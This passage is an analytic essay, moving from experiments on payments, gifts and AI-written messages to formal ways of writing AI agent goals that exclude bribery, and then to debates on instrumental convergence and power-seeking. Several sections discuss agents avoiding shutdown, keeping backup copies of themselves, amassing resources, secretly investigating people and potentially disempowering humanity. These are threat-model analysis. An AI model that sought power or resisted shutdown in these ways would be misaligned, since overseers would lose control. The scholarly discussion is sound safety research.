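All these siting studies asked about imaginary offers, but a Swedish trial during the COVID-19 pandemic made real ones and followed people after the payments stopped. In *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) test Sandel's warning, which they quote, that such payments diminish "the spirit of altruism". In 2021, researchers offered 1,131 randomly chosen people 200 kronor (about $24) for a first vaccine dose and offered 3,888 others nothing. The payment raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points within 30 days.

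The study offered no money for the second and third doses, so people who had come to expect it might have skipped them. Official records and later surveys showed no sign of this. In the surveys, people who had been offered money felt as obliged to get vaccinated for the good of society as people who had not. They also trusted the health authorities as much, were as likely to have given blood, and donated as much of their own money to a charity that provides vaccines in poorly served areas. On all 21 of their measures, Schneider and colleagues could rule out harm as large as a fifth of a standard deviation, an effect size that statisticians conventionally call small.

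This is much stronger evidence than the Gothenburg experiment, which had about a twentieth as many participants. Trials of payments for healthy behavior lead to a similar conclusion. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2013 review, describes an earlier analysis of 19 studies in which smokers got rewards for quitting. More of them quit while the rewards lasted, and afterwards they did no worse than smokers who had never been offered any. In the largest study, the rewarded smokers were still doing better after 15 months.

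Sandel could reply that one payment of $24 differs greatly from living for decades in a society that pays for everything, and no trial has lasted that long. He could also point out that averages hide differences between people. *Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing* (Eßer 2026), a survey of about 2,600 Germans, found that drawing attention to a carbon price on fuel strengthened their unpaid motives on average but weakened them in some groups. Still, the largest experiments have not found that payment destroys the wish to do good, and anyone who claims that it generally does has to explain why.

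### What a gift's price tells the recipient

Blood donation and vaccination are also rather unlike friendship. A patient doesn't need her blood donor to be fond of her, but someone who gets a birthday present usually hopes the giver is. The economist Joel Waldfogel has calculated the "deadweight loss of Christmas," the value lost when people give presents that the recipients wouldn't have chosen, rather than cash. He blames the stigma of giving money. Sandel replies that this stigma may be justified between lovers or spouses, because choosing a present takes attention and thought.

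In *Money can't buy love*, Flynn and Adams (2009) report three studies of whether people appreciate more expensive presents more. Givers expected them to, because they assumed that a higher price would seem more thoughtful, but recipients' appreciation was unrelated to the price. In the study of engagement rings, the more a man had spent, the more he thought his fiancée appreciated the ring, but women with more expensive rings did not report appreciating them more.

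The result suggests that recipients look for signs of care, and that price is a poorer sign of it than givers think. A rich suitor may therefore not impress someone by doubling his budget, though an expensive ring might still show care if he had plainly saved for two years to buy it. The result doesn't show that money spoils a present, since nearly everyone in the studies had bought the gift. People may also be reluctant to admit, even in a questionnaire, that they would have liked a more expensive one.

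### Messages that somebody else wrote

In 2023 the communication researchers Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei published an experiment similar to Sandel's case of the bought wedding toast. They asked 208 adults to imagine a good friend called Taylor, and to write to Taylor about feeling burned out, a conflict with a colleague or an upcoming birthday. The researchers then told everyone that Taylor had sent a thoughtful reply. They told some that Taylor had written and revised it alone, others that an AI system had helped revise it, and others that a member of a writing community had helped.

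Participants who learned that Taylor, an imaginary friend, had used an AI for help thought Taylor had made less effort. They were also less satisfied with the friendship and less sure where they stood with Taylor. They reacted badly to help from another person too, so this was not simply prejudice against machines. They wanted Taylor to have made the effort personally. People would probably give a real friend of twenty years more benefit of the doubt.

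Later experiments used people's real troubles. In a study published in 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation and sent them a reply written by either a person or a chatbot. The researchers chose separately whether to label the reply as human or AI, so some people believed a chatbot's reply came from a person and others believed a person's reply came from a chatbot. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI, regardless of who had written it.

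Matan Rubin and colleagues found the same effect of labels in nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in 2025. AI wrote all the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written theirs found them more empathic and supportive. The label mattered most when a reply expressed shared feeling or care, which makes sense because a machine can understand a problem without caring about it. Participants who suspected, without being told, that the supposed human had used AI found the reply less supportive.

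Onlookers react differently. In four experiments that Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues published in 2025, 556 people read about other people's experiences and compared replies from AI and from humans, including trained crisis workers. The participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which were which. They were judging how well the replies were written, and a reply can be well written even if nobody means it. A person who has just described her own divorce may care more about whether anyone means what the reply says.

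An AI label can therefore take away some, but not all, of a message's value to its recipient. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment, people still felt somewhat heard by replies they believed a machine had written. The large field studies found little or no loss from payment for goods such as blood and vaccination, which work whatever the motive. The largest recorded falls were 22 percentage points among the women in Gothenburg, a small subgroup, and 26 points in Wolfenschiessen, where the offer was hypothetical.

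In the experiments with labels, the loss also depends on what the recipient believes. Someone who hides his ghostwriter keeps his friend's goodwill as long as the friend suspects nothing. But these experiments measure only what recipients think and feel, so they could not have detected a loss the recipient is unaware of, such as that of the shy son whose companion is secretly paid.

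## How a goal can be written so that buying the result does not count

Suppose engineers give an AI agent the final goal of winning a chemistry prize, and they do not want winning by bribing the jury to count as success. The agent will pursue the satisfaction condition they write, so that condition has to rule out bribery.

The most obvious way to write a goal is to describe how the world should be at the end, for example that the agent's name is on the list of winners and the medal is in its display case. This is a *state goal*, because only the final state matters. It gives the same score to a contestant who earned the medal and one who bribed the jury, if their final states match in every respect the goal covers.

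An agent can change the traces of a payment afterwards, but not the fact that it paid. When an agent bribes a jury, the jurors remember the bribe and a bank has a record of it. These traces distinguish the two final states, so the goal could require that there be none. But an agent could meet that requirement by bribing the jury, deleting the bank's records and waiting for the jurors to die.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a formal way to make a goal depend on the past. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ. Its *history* is the whole sequence, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), and a *utility function* u assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. The simplest goal that excludes bribery is then:

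u(h) = 1 if the agent holds the prize at the end of h and h contains no payment to the judges; otherwise u(h) = 0.

This is a *history condition*, meaning that whether the goal is satisfied depends on how the result came about as well as on the result itself. Jones's goal of reaching C without going through B was of this kind. Once the agent pays a judge, u stays at 0 whatever the agent does next.

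Three contestants help to compare other ways engineers could write the exclusion. A donor gives money to the academy that awards the prize, but her work would have won anyway. A builder spends a fortune on a laboratory and makes the winning discovery there. A briber secretly pays the jurors to choose his mediocre work. A good condition should accept the builder and reject the briber. It should probably accept the donor if the jurors really judged her work.

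### No payment in the record

The simple goal needs a list P of the actions that count as paying the judges. The agent succeeds if it holds the prize and no action aₜ in its history is in P. The builder passes, but the briber fails even if nobody else ever learns of the bribe, because the bribe is in the briber's own history. The donor also fails if P includes gifts to the academy. That is harsh, but anyone with the full history can at least check the result.

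P is hard to write because a formula has to contain the whole definition of a bribe, whereas a person who says "no bribes" can rely on the listener to recognize one. Many buyers of British titles dealt with a broker, and an agent could similarly hire a consultant who needs no explicit instructions to bribe the jurors, or find well-paid jobs for the jurors' children. If P covers only cash, the agent can offer favors instead, but if it covers everything that might please a juror, it rules out giving a good lecture.

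### No path from the money through the jury

Engineers could instead look at what the money did. It can reach the award by two routes:

money → laboratory → discovery → award

money → jurors' favor → award

Banning every causal path from spending to the award would disqualify the builder and anyone who had bought lab equipment. The engineers therefore have to ban only the second route.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. They want the agent to have no incentive to control the delicate part, rather than an incentive to control it well. For the prize, the delicate part is the jurors' favor, Z.

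The engineers choose a default action d, such as submitting the work and paying nobody, and estimate the level of favor that would follow, Z(d). They then score each possible action a as if the jurors' favor had stayed at that level, while everything else responds to a as usual:

score(a) = U(a, Z(d))

A bribe adds nothing to the score because it changes only the jurors' favor, whereas the improvement a laboratory makes to the work counts in full. The donor's win also counts, since her work would win with the jurors' favor at its default level.

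Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. A path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it sees no gain in pushing and takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. In a version where the agent had a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then collected the 10.

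Similarly, if an admirer had already bribed a jury, a path-specific agent could accept the prize with full credit, because the jurors' default favor would include the effect of the bribe. The method removes the agent's own motive for bribery, which is weaker than requiring that nobody bought the prize.

The method relies on a test restated in *MONA* (2025): an agent has an incentive to control something if and only if a causal path runs from its decision through that thing to its utility. *MONA* applies the test to agents that optimize one step at a time and receive a separate reward for approval, and proves that, unlike ordinary learning agents, they have no incentive to control later states.

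An agent with no incentive to change something can still change it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system, treating the users' preferences as delicate. The preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. They still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to charm a jury might charm it by presenting its results well. That would hardly be bribery, but an engineer who wants the jurors' opinions to stay independent needs more than this method.

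### The same award without the spending

The wish to accept the donor suggests a more direct condition. Let m be the money a contestant spent, and let A = 1 if she wins. Write A(m = 0) for what the jury would have decided if she had spent nothing. The condition is:

A = 1 and A(m = 0) = 1

The donor passes and the briber fails, but the builder fails too, because there would have been no discovery without the laboratory. The engineers can fix this by asking what the jury would have decided about the same work without the money, or A(m = 0, same work), which is nearly the path-specific calculation.

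An agent could also exploit the condition by arranging a backup, such as a partner who will bribe the jury if the agent does not. The agent's own bribe then makes no difference to the result, so it meets the condition even though it has plainly bought the prize.

Definitions of harm differ in the same way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts causal accounts, on which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, with counterfactual accounts, on which it harms her if she would have been better off without it. The backup bribe is a cause of the award, even though the award would have come anyway. The engineers could account for such bribes in the prize example by setting everyone's payments to zero in the calculation, not only the agent's.

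### The jurors' reasons

Suppose the jurors took the donor's money and never opened her file, though without the money they would have read it and chosen her. She still meets the counterfactual condition, but nobody has judged her work. To exclude this case, the goal has to specify why the jurors voted for her.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal account of intention that can be applied to jurors as well as machines. An agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental to its utility. A causal path must therefore run from the decision through the outcome to the utility. For a juror who sells a vote, the path is:

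vote → fee → juror's benefit

If the juror gets the fee however they vote, the first arrow, from the vote to the fee, is missing, so the juror cannot be voting in order to get it. This fits the earlier observation that a judge's salary does not spoil a verdict. But the test misses a bribe paid in advance. A juror who has already spent the money may vote for the briber out of gratitude, even though the vote brings no further fee.

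Another formula also covers gratitude. Let J(w, m) be the jury's vote on work w after a payment m. The goal could require that J(w, m) = J(w, 0) for every w and m, and that J favors better work over worse. This is the idea of robustness from the discussion of friendship. The jurors who never opened the file violate it, since they would also have sold the prize to a worse chemist.

Even this formula doesn't quite capture a juror's reason for voting. A juror who votes for the best work only because she fears exposure satisfies it as well as one who admires the work. The two always vote the same way, so the difference between them is in what they think.

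The three contestants fare as follows, if the donor's jurors did read her papers.

| Condition | Donor who would have won anyway | Builder of a laboratory | Secret briber |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment in the record | Fails, if gifts to the academy count | Passes | Fails, unless someone else makes the payment |
| No path from the money through the jurors' favor | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Same award without the spending | Passes | Fails, unless the formula holds the work fixed | Fails |
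| Jurors voted for the right reason | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The path condition sorts all three correctly without requiring the agent to know what the jurors think. It is probably the best of the four for most purposes, though it needs a further clause against bribes paid by other people. The condition on reasons comes closest to capturing what makes something an honor, but it is by far the hardest to check.

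### What an ordinary reward cannot express

Engineers often specify goals as rewards. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current step. Some researchers hold that maximizing such rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes, a claim they call the reward hypothesis.

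In the following small example, no Markov reward on the states matches the simple prize goal. The agent first chooses whether to pay the jury, and then whether to accept the prize. The jury offers the prize either way, and at the second choice the current state does not show whether the agent paid. The goal gives 1 for not paying and then accepting, and 0 for the other three combinations. Paying and declining must therefore earn the same total reward as not paying and declining. Declining earns the same reward in both cases, so paying and not paying must also earn the same reward. But then paying and accepting earns as much as not paying and accepting, which contradicts the goal.

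Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that such gaps exist for three notions of a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. When they sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, they nearly always found some that no reward could express. They also found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does.

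An engineer could still fine the agent for paying the jury. If the fine is larger than the value of the prize, the agent does best by paying nobody, as intended. If the fine is too small, it becomes a price the agent is willing to pay, as the fine in Haifa may have been for the parents there. But even with a large fine, an agent that has already paid the jury would gain by accepting the prize, whereas under the history goal the prize would be worth nothing to it.

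Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a reward's whole ranking of policies matters, not just which policy comes first, because finding the best one is often impossible in a complex environment. A partly trained agent may well have already paid somebody, and its reward should not then encourage it to collect the prize.

Other ways of writing objectives also have gaps. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms and found none that was both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. Even an arbitrary utility function over histories cannot express some preferences, such as wanting at least a 50 percent chance of the prize and not caring about any increase beyond that. For winning to count at all, the function has to value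 it above losing, and the agent then prefers a 60 percent chance to a 50 percent one.

### Memory, causes and other minds

Adding memory solves the problem in the two-choice example. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the negative results of Abel and colleagues concern rewards that are Markov with respect to the environment's own states. If the state also includes one bit that records whether the agent has ever paid a judge, an ordinary reward works. The agent gets 1 for accepting the prize if it has never paid a judge, and 0 for everything else.

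A *reward machine*, which does this systematically, has a few internal states that change as events occur, and its current state helps to set the reward. For the prize, it needs a "clean" state and a "paid" state, with no way back from "paid" to "clean". *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that such a machine remembers enough for standard learning algorithms to work on a history-dependent goal, and extends reward machines to rewards that vary by chance. But a standard reward machine has limited memory. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), which proposes a more powerful kind, says the standard kind is unsuitable for tasks that involve counting. An example would be requiring the agent to return every gift before the vote, however many there are.

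Memory isn't enough for the counterfactual condition, because no record shows what the jury would have done otherwise. Skalse and Abate study *modal* tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as on what does, such as always being able to return to the starting point. They prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the task does, but unless the task is trivial, no single reward does so in every environment. To write such a reward, an engineer would have to work out by hand which states allow a return. For the prize, she would have to know in advance how each jury responds to money, and a reward that suited one jury could be wrong for the next. Skalse and Abate add that special algorithms can still solve some modal tasks.

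The agent therefore needs a causal model of the jury, and experiments may not be enough to give it one. Suppose an experiment finds that half of the contestants who pay win, and so do half of those who pay nothing. At least two explanations fit this result. Payment may never change a vote, in which case every paying winner would have won anyway. Or half of the juries may be corrupt and choose only contestants who pay, while the other half are honest and would choose any of these contestants except those who offer money. In that case, none of the paying winners would have won without paying.

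According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observation and experiment, even combined, cannot in general reveal what would have happened to people if they had chosen a different action, unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the causes. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues rely on simulations or extra assumptions because experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects that last more than one time step.

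*HypRL* (2025) may help with part of this, because it trains agents on objectives that compare several histories, such as the paths of two different agents. An engineer could write a similar objective that compares the actual award with the award that would have been made without the payment. But the agent would still have to predict what would have happened without the payment, because that history never occurred.

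To judge the jurors' reasons, the agent also needs a model of what they want and believe. It could compare their votes on different work, read their written opinions and check whether they had opened the file. A human investigator would do roughly the same, and the agent, like the investigator, could be wrong about a clever juror.

### Planning for such a goal

A planner can in principle pursue a goal over histories. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximize reward in an unknown environment. They replace the reward with a *continuous* utility function over histories and prove that a best policy exists for every such function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of the history determines the utility to any desired precision. A prize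 goal with a fixed award date is continuous because nothing after that date affects the utility.

Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent might get a higher score the longer it waits before accepting a prize, but 0 if it waits forever. Whatever date it plans to accept on, waiting another year would score higher.

AIXI is not computable, so the result shows that the goal makes sense for an ideal planner, but not that anyone can build such a planner. Utility functions over histories are also so flexible that random twitching is optimal for some of them. So the fact that an engineer can write such a goal is no evidence that real agents will have it.

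Learning to pursue the goal by trial and error imposes another limit. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually." In an unknown environment, a learning algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after finitely many interactions only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether the agent has met the goal. "Pay no judge before the award date" meets this condition, but "never pay a judge" does not. An engineer who wants the guarantee would need to set a deadline, but the goal would then allow the agent to pay a judge afterward.

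More expressive goals are often harder to work with. Abel and Ho note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) that Markov rewards suit *dynamic programming*, which solves a long problem by breaking it into smaller ones. Rewards that can depend on the entire history lose much of this advantage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible combinations of action and observation at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of twenty steps.

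The simple prize goal avoids most of this difficulty. It needs only one bit of memory, and the main work is defining a payment carefully. The path condition also needs a causal model of how money affects the jury. If the goal depends on the jurors' reasons, the agent may hold the medal and still not know whether it has succeeded.

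## Whether resources still help an agent with such a goal

A chemist who wants to win a prize honestly has no use for money as a bribe, but she may badly want it for a new spectrometer. Similarly, a history condition in an AI agent's goal makes one use of resources worthless to the agent, so how much resources help it depends on their other uses.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests that resources would still be very useful to such an agent, since they are supposed to help with a wide range of goals. Other researchers have since tried to prove the thesis mathematically, and one result seems to make goals about histories an exception.

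### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and gives "money is power" as an example. It measures an agent's power by how well the agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each state an agent might end up in is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, while one that can choose the better of two gets 2/3.

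"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in many environments, the best policy for most goals keeps options open. As a rough illustration of the proof, suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to three, and the agent will stay for good in whichever room it picks. If a goal gives the four rooms different scores, the best room is behind the second door in three quarters of the possible ways to assign those scores. Being shut down is like going through the first door because it leaves only one future, so for most goals the best policy avoids it. The theorems are about options in general, and extending them to money or influence is an informal step, though it seems natural.

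The forum post *a prince a pauper power panama* gives an intuitive reason why wealth almost never puts its owner at a disadvantage. In Mark Twain's novel *The Prince and the Pauper*, the prince can put on rags without asking permission, but the pauper can become a prince only because the prince allows it. Likewise, a rich man can leave everything behind and live in the woods.

All this assumes that a goal scores the states an agent reaches. A goal can also score the complete record of what the agent did and observed, as the formal prize goal does. Suppose an agent accepts or refuses a fortune, then presses one of two buttons on each of three days. If the agent is rich, the buttons do different things, such as hiring a chemist or a publicist, but if it is poor, they do nothing. If we count only what happens in the world, a rich agent has eight possible futures and a poor agent has one, so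 if the scores are random, a rich future scores highest eight times out of nine.

A goal over complete histories, however, can also score the button presses, including those that did nothing. There are then eight histories on each side. Swapping the scores of matching histories turns any goal that favors taking the fortune into one that favors refusing it. Half of all such goals therefore favor taking it and half favor refusing it, so the convergence disappears.

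This does not show that resources are useless for winning a prize honestly. The result concerns goals with no structure. One of them might give 0.9 to a poor agent that presses left, left, right and 0.1 to one that presses left, left, left. The prize goal gives a high score to every history in which the agent wins the prize without paying the judges, and ignores almost everything else. If we swap its scores as before, we get a goal that rewards an agent for pressing dead buttons in the right order, which no engineer would write. The existence of such goals is no evidence about what helps an agent win a prize.

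Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar problem for the theorems used to argue that most goals favor power. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland," a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most goals favor going there. A sophisticated agent would surely see that these states are much alike, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. The dead buttons likewise add histories without adding anything that an ordinary goal is about.

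Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent with a given goal by looking at shuffled versions of that goal. His example is that he would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. If we list many other crimes he could commit against her, most ways of shuffling his values will favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. The objection applies equally to the result about histories. To find out whether resources help an agent with the prize goal, we have to look at what resources would do for that particular goal.

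### Wealth that adds nothing, or gets in the way

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because doing so would delay the milk. Resources can also be of little use when a goal must be achieved in a particular way. For example, a million dollars would do little to help someone whose goal is to walk home tonight.

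A larger menu of options can also be a burden, because choosing takes longer and, as Gallow points out, people with smaller menus may react with "resentment and competition," which damages relationships. This is a nuisance at worst for an agent that wants milk or paperclips, since it can buy from people who dislike it, but if an agent wants a friend, damaging the relationship may mean failing at the goal itself.

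Giving the money away may not solve the problem, and the story of the prince is misleading on this point. An agent can get rid of inconvenient wealth if its goal is about the present, but that may not work if the goal is about the past. Wearing rags doesn't change the fact that the prince grew up rich. If someone's goal is to succeed without ever having been rich, accepting a fortune for one day defeats it.

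Gallow's theorems allow for goals like this. He distinguishes *small-world* decisions, in which different choices could lead to the same outcome, from *grand-world* decisions, in which the description of an outcome includes the choice that led to it. "Holding the medal" could be an outcome in a small-world decision, but "holding the medal without having paid for it" requires a grand-world one because it includes how the agent got the medal. Gallow proves that every act available in a grand-world decision is the best one under infinitely many possible desires. If Sia's desires are random and she has a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them would make her rich.

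He does find a bias in longer sequences of choices. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. She will probably wait on the first day, because she would take the first prize only if she wanted it more than each of the later ones. This is a bias toward having more choices later, which is not quite a bias toward resources or even survival. In another of his examples, the bias favors playing Russian roulette over leaving the game safely, because each time Sia survives, she faces the same choice again.

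Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that most agents have reason to seek power. In his framework, an agent chooses among *lotteries*, each of which gives a probability to every possible outcome. He then defines several ways in which one position can be more powerful than another. Two of them matter most here:

- By *inclusion*, a position is more powerful if it offers every lottery that the other offers, and at least one more. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it, because it cannot do worse there and may do better.
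- By *interiority*, a position is more powerful if it extends the range of lotteries in every direction. Whatever the agent wants, it can then get a better chance of it, so any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer this position.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might give an agent power by interiority, but he admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization." The prize goal shows how much idealization is needed. Suppose there are three outcomes: an earned prize, a bought prize and no prize. A fortune that can only be used to bribe the jury lets the agent guarantee a bought prize, but it doesn't raise the agent's best available chance of an earned one. The agent gains power by inclusion but not by interiority, and that gain is useless to it if it wants only an earned prize. The fortune would give it power by interiority only by raising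 the chance of an earned prize, and whether it can do that is the point in dispute.

Even inclusion fails if becoming powerful rules something out. Tarsney thinks inclusion rarely or never holds exactly in real life, because most choices close off some possibilities that other choices leave open. He notes that in a world with many powerful agents, seeking power may mean giving up "a quiet, carefree, private life." It may also deprive an agent of admiration from people who know that it can't do anything for them.

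He also proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals in every case. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a chance of 1/3 for each of the rest. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second, because a chance of 1/2 is better than 1/3. An agent that cares only about an earned prize is of the second kind, so protection against disasters is worth something to it only if it raises the chance of earning that prize.

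Tarsney expects his theorems to be more informative about agents that have a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility could not do better in any other position. This applies even to an agent that wants freely given love. If it can make sure that someone loves it, her love hardly seems free, but power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to involve force. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with anyone who asked for different toppings. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza without forcing anyone. A man so lovable that anyone he got to know would come to love him would have the same kind of power over love, and he could not get it from an army or a fortune.

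### What money can still do

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin sets out the intuitive case for resources before criticizing it. An agent with more energy than it needs can sell the surplus and buy whatever its goal requires. The political philosopher John Rawls relied on a related idea when he argued that rational people want certain "primary goods" whatever else they want.

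Nobody can trade jewels for an earned prize, so the last trade in this chain is impossible. But the argument still holds if money can buy something that helps, and it can buy conditions in which the good may arise, as it did for the matchmaker's client. With enough money, a violinist who wants to win a competition by her own playing can take lessons, give up her day job to practice, and travel to the audition.

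An AI agent could also use resources for training, time and opportunity. But while a violinist's money is separate from the playing, an AI agent thinks with computing power, so it can't consider a single step of a proof without using some. If its goal literally excluded any result obtained by using computing power, no proof it found would count.

Engineers would need to set a limit instead. Suppose the agent may use one hour of computing on a given machine to find the proof. A second machine wouldn't help during that hour, but the agent could use it beforehand to practice on thousands of similar problems, just as a chess player who can't buy more time on the clock can pay a coach before the game.

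Bostrom describes uses of resources that have little to do with producing the result. An agent that cared only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet, would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, both to calculate better ways of using that volume and to build stronger defenses around it. Once it could build self-replicating probes, expansion would take so few resources that even a slight benefit would justify it. The prize-seeking agent could similarly use computing power to choose a research problem, protect its laboratory from fire and theft, and keep backup copies of itself until the award, all without paying a juror. The agent might also pay to guard the jurors against rivals' bribes, which is harder to classify because it would be spending money on the jury to keep it honest.

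Bostrom adds that an agent with even a very modest goal may never have enough resources. Suppose its goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. Each test is worth less than the one before, but an agent that maximizes expected utility will continue as long as testing has no relevant downside and the agent has nothing better to do.

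A condition on the jurors' reasons seems to make this problem worse, because an agent can count paperclips but can't see why a juror voted as she did. It could spend almost any amount on interviewing jurors, searching their bank records or simulating how they would have voted on other work, and still have some doubt about their reasons.

When a good depends on other people, though, checking whether you have it often damages it. A man who hires detectives to find out whether his friend really likes him gives the friend a good reason to stop liking him. Jurors who learned that a contestant was going through their accounts might vote for her out of fear. An agent that understood this would leave some doubts alone, while an agent that wanted paperclips would have no such reason to hold back, because counting paperclips doesn't spoil them. But this restraint is only partial, because the agent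 could investigate in secret. It could also check its own records as often as it liked, just as a climber can keep looking up her route without making the climb any less hers.

An agent might also dislike seeking power, whatever it could do with the power. Tarsney grants that such an aversion could be strong enough to outweigh any benefit, so no means is certain to attract every agent. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The two possibilities roughly cancel out, and agents may still be more likely on balance to choose power.

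That is a fair reply about an unknown agent, but here we assume we know the goal. A history condition is also different from an aversion to power. The honest chemist rejects one way of getting one result, but she may want a bigger laboratory as much as anyone.

### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how these considerations combine. Suppose an agent's goal assigns a utility of 1 to an earned prize and 0 to anything else, so its expected utility equals its chance of earning a prize. That chance is 0.2 if the agent works honestly without wealth. The value of wealth to the agent is how much it changes that chance.

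| What wealth does | Chance of an earned prize | Value of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Buys judges and nothing else | 0.20 | 0 |
| Buys a laboratory, and every win counts as earned | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Buys a laboratory, but 40% of wins no longer count | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Buys a laboratory, but one third of wins no longer count | 0.20 | 0 |

In the third row, the agent wins more often than it would without wealth, but fewer of its wins satisfy the goal. Perhaps hired assistants made some of the discoveries, or the jurors were more impressed by the famous laboratory than by its results.

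If wealth raises the chance of winning from p to r, but a share q of the wins no longer counts, it helps the agent only when r(1 − q) is greater than p, which means q must be less than 1 − p/r. In the example, this limit is 1 − 0.2/0.3, or one third. If the laboratory raised the chance of winning to 0.8, the limit would be three quarters. Very effective resources can therefore be worth having even if most of the agent's wins no longer count.

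The loss in the third row also depends on the assumption that the agent can't leave its fortune in the bank. If it can, and goes on working as before, its chance returns to 0.2, and wealth neither helps nor hurts it. Wealth hurts the agent only if owning it spoils some of the wins. That could happen if jurors hope for a donation and favor rich contestants who have never offered one. Friendship is more vulnerable to this problem than chemistry, because a flatterer may hang around a rich man for years hoping to get something.

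So far the agent has received its wealth for free. Gallow notes that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time more and would probably fail. Suppose our agent would need years to make its fortune. If it succeeded, it would have the untainted 0.3 chance at the prize, but if it failed, it would have only enough time left for a 0.1 chance. Trying to get rich is then better than honest work only if it is more likely than not to succeed. With a 30 percent chance of success, the agent's overall chance of an earned prize would be 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16.

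For an agent whose goal is to earn a prize, seeking a fortune is much better than doing nothing but worse than spending those years in the laboratory. Sharadin argues that such comparisons are essential. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, he thinks, an action promotes a goal only compared with some other action. His example is Artie, a philosopher who wants tenure. Publishing now and then promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The claim that resources help with almost any goal may be appealing partly because it leaves out the alternative.

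A common reply is that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right when those desires are unknown, but in this example the main drawback is lost time. An AI agent that can copy itself might have some copies make money while others do chemistry, so making the fortune would take little time from the research. For such an agent, the share of wins that no longer count is more likely to matter than the lost time.

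### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about dangerous AI often conflate. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that such agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

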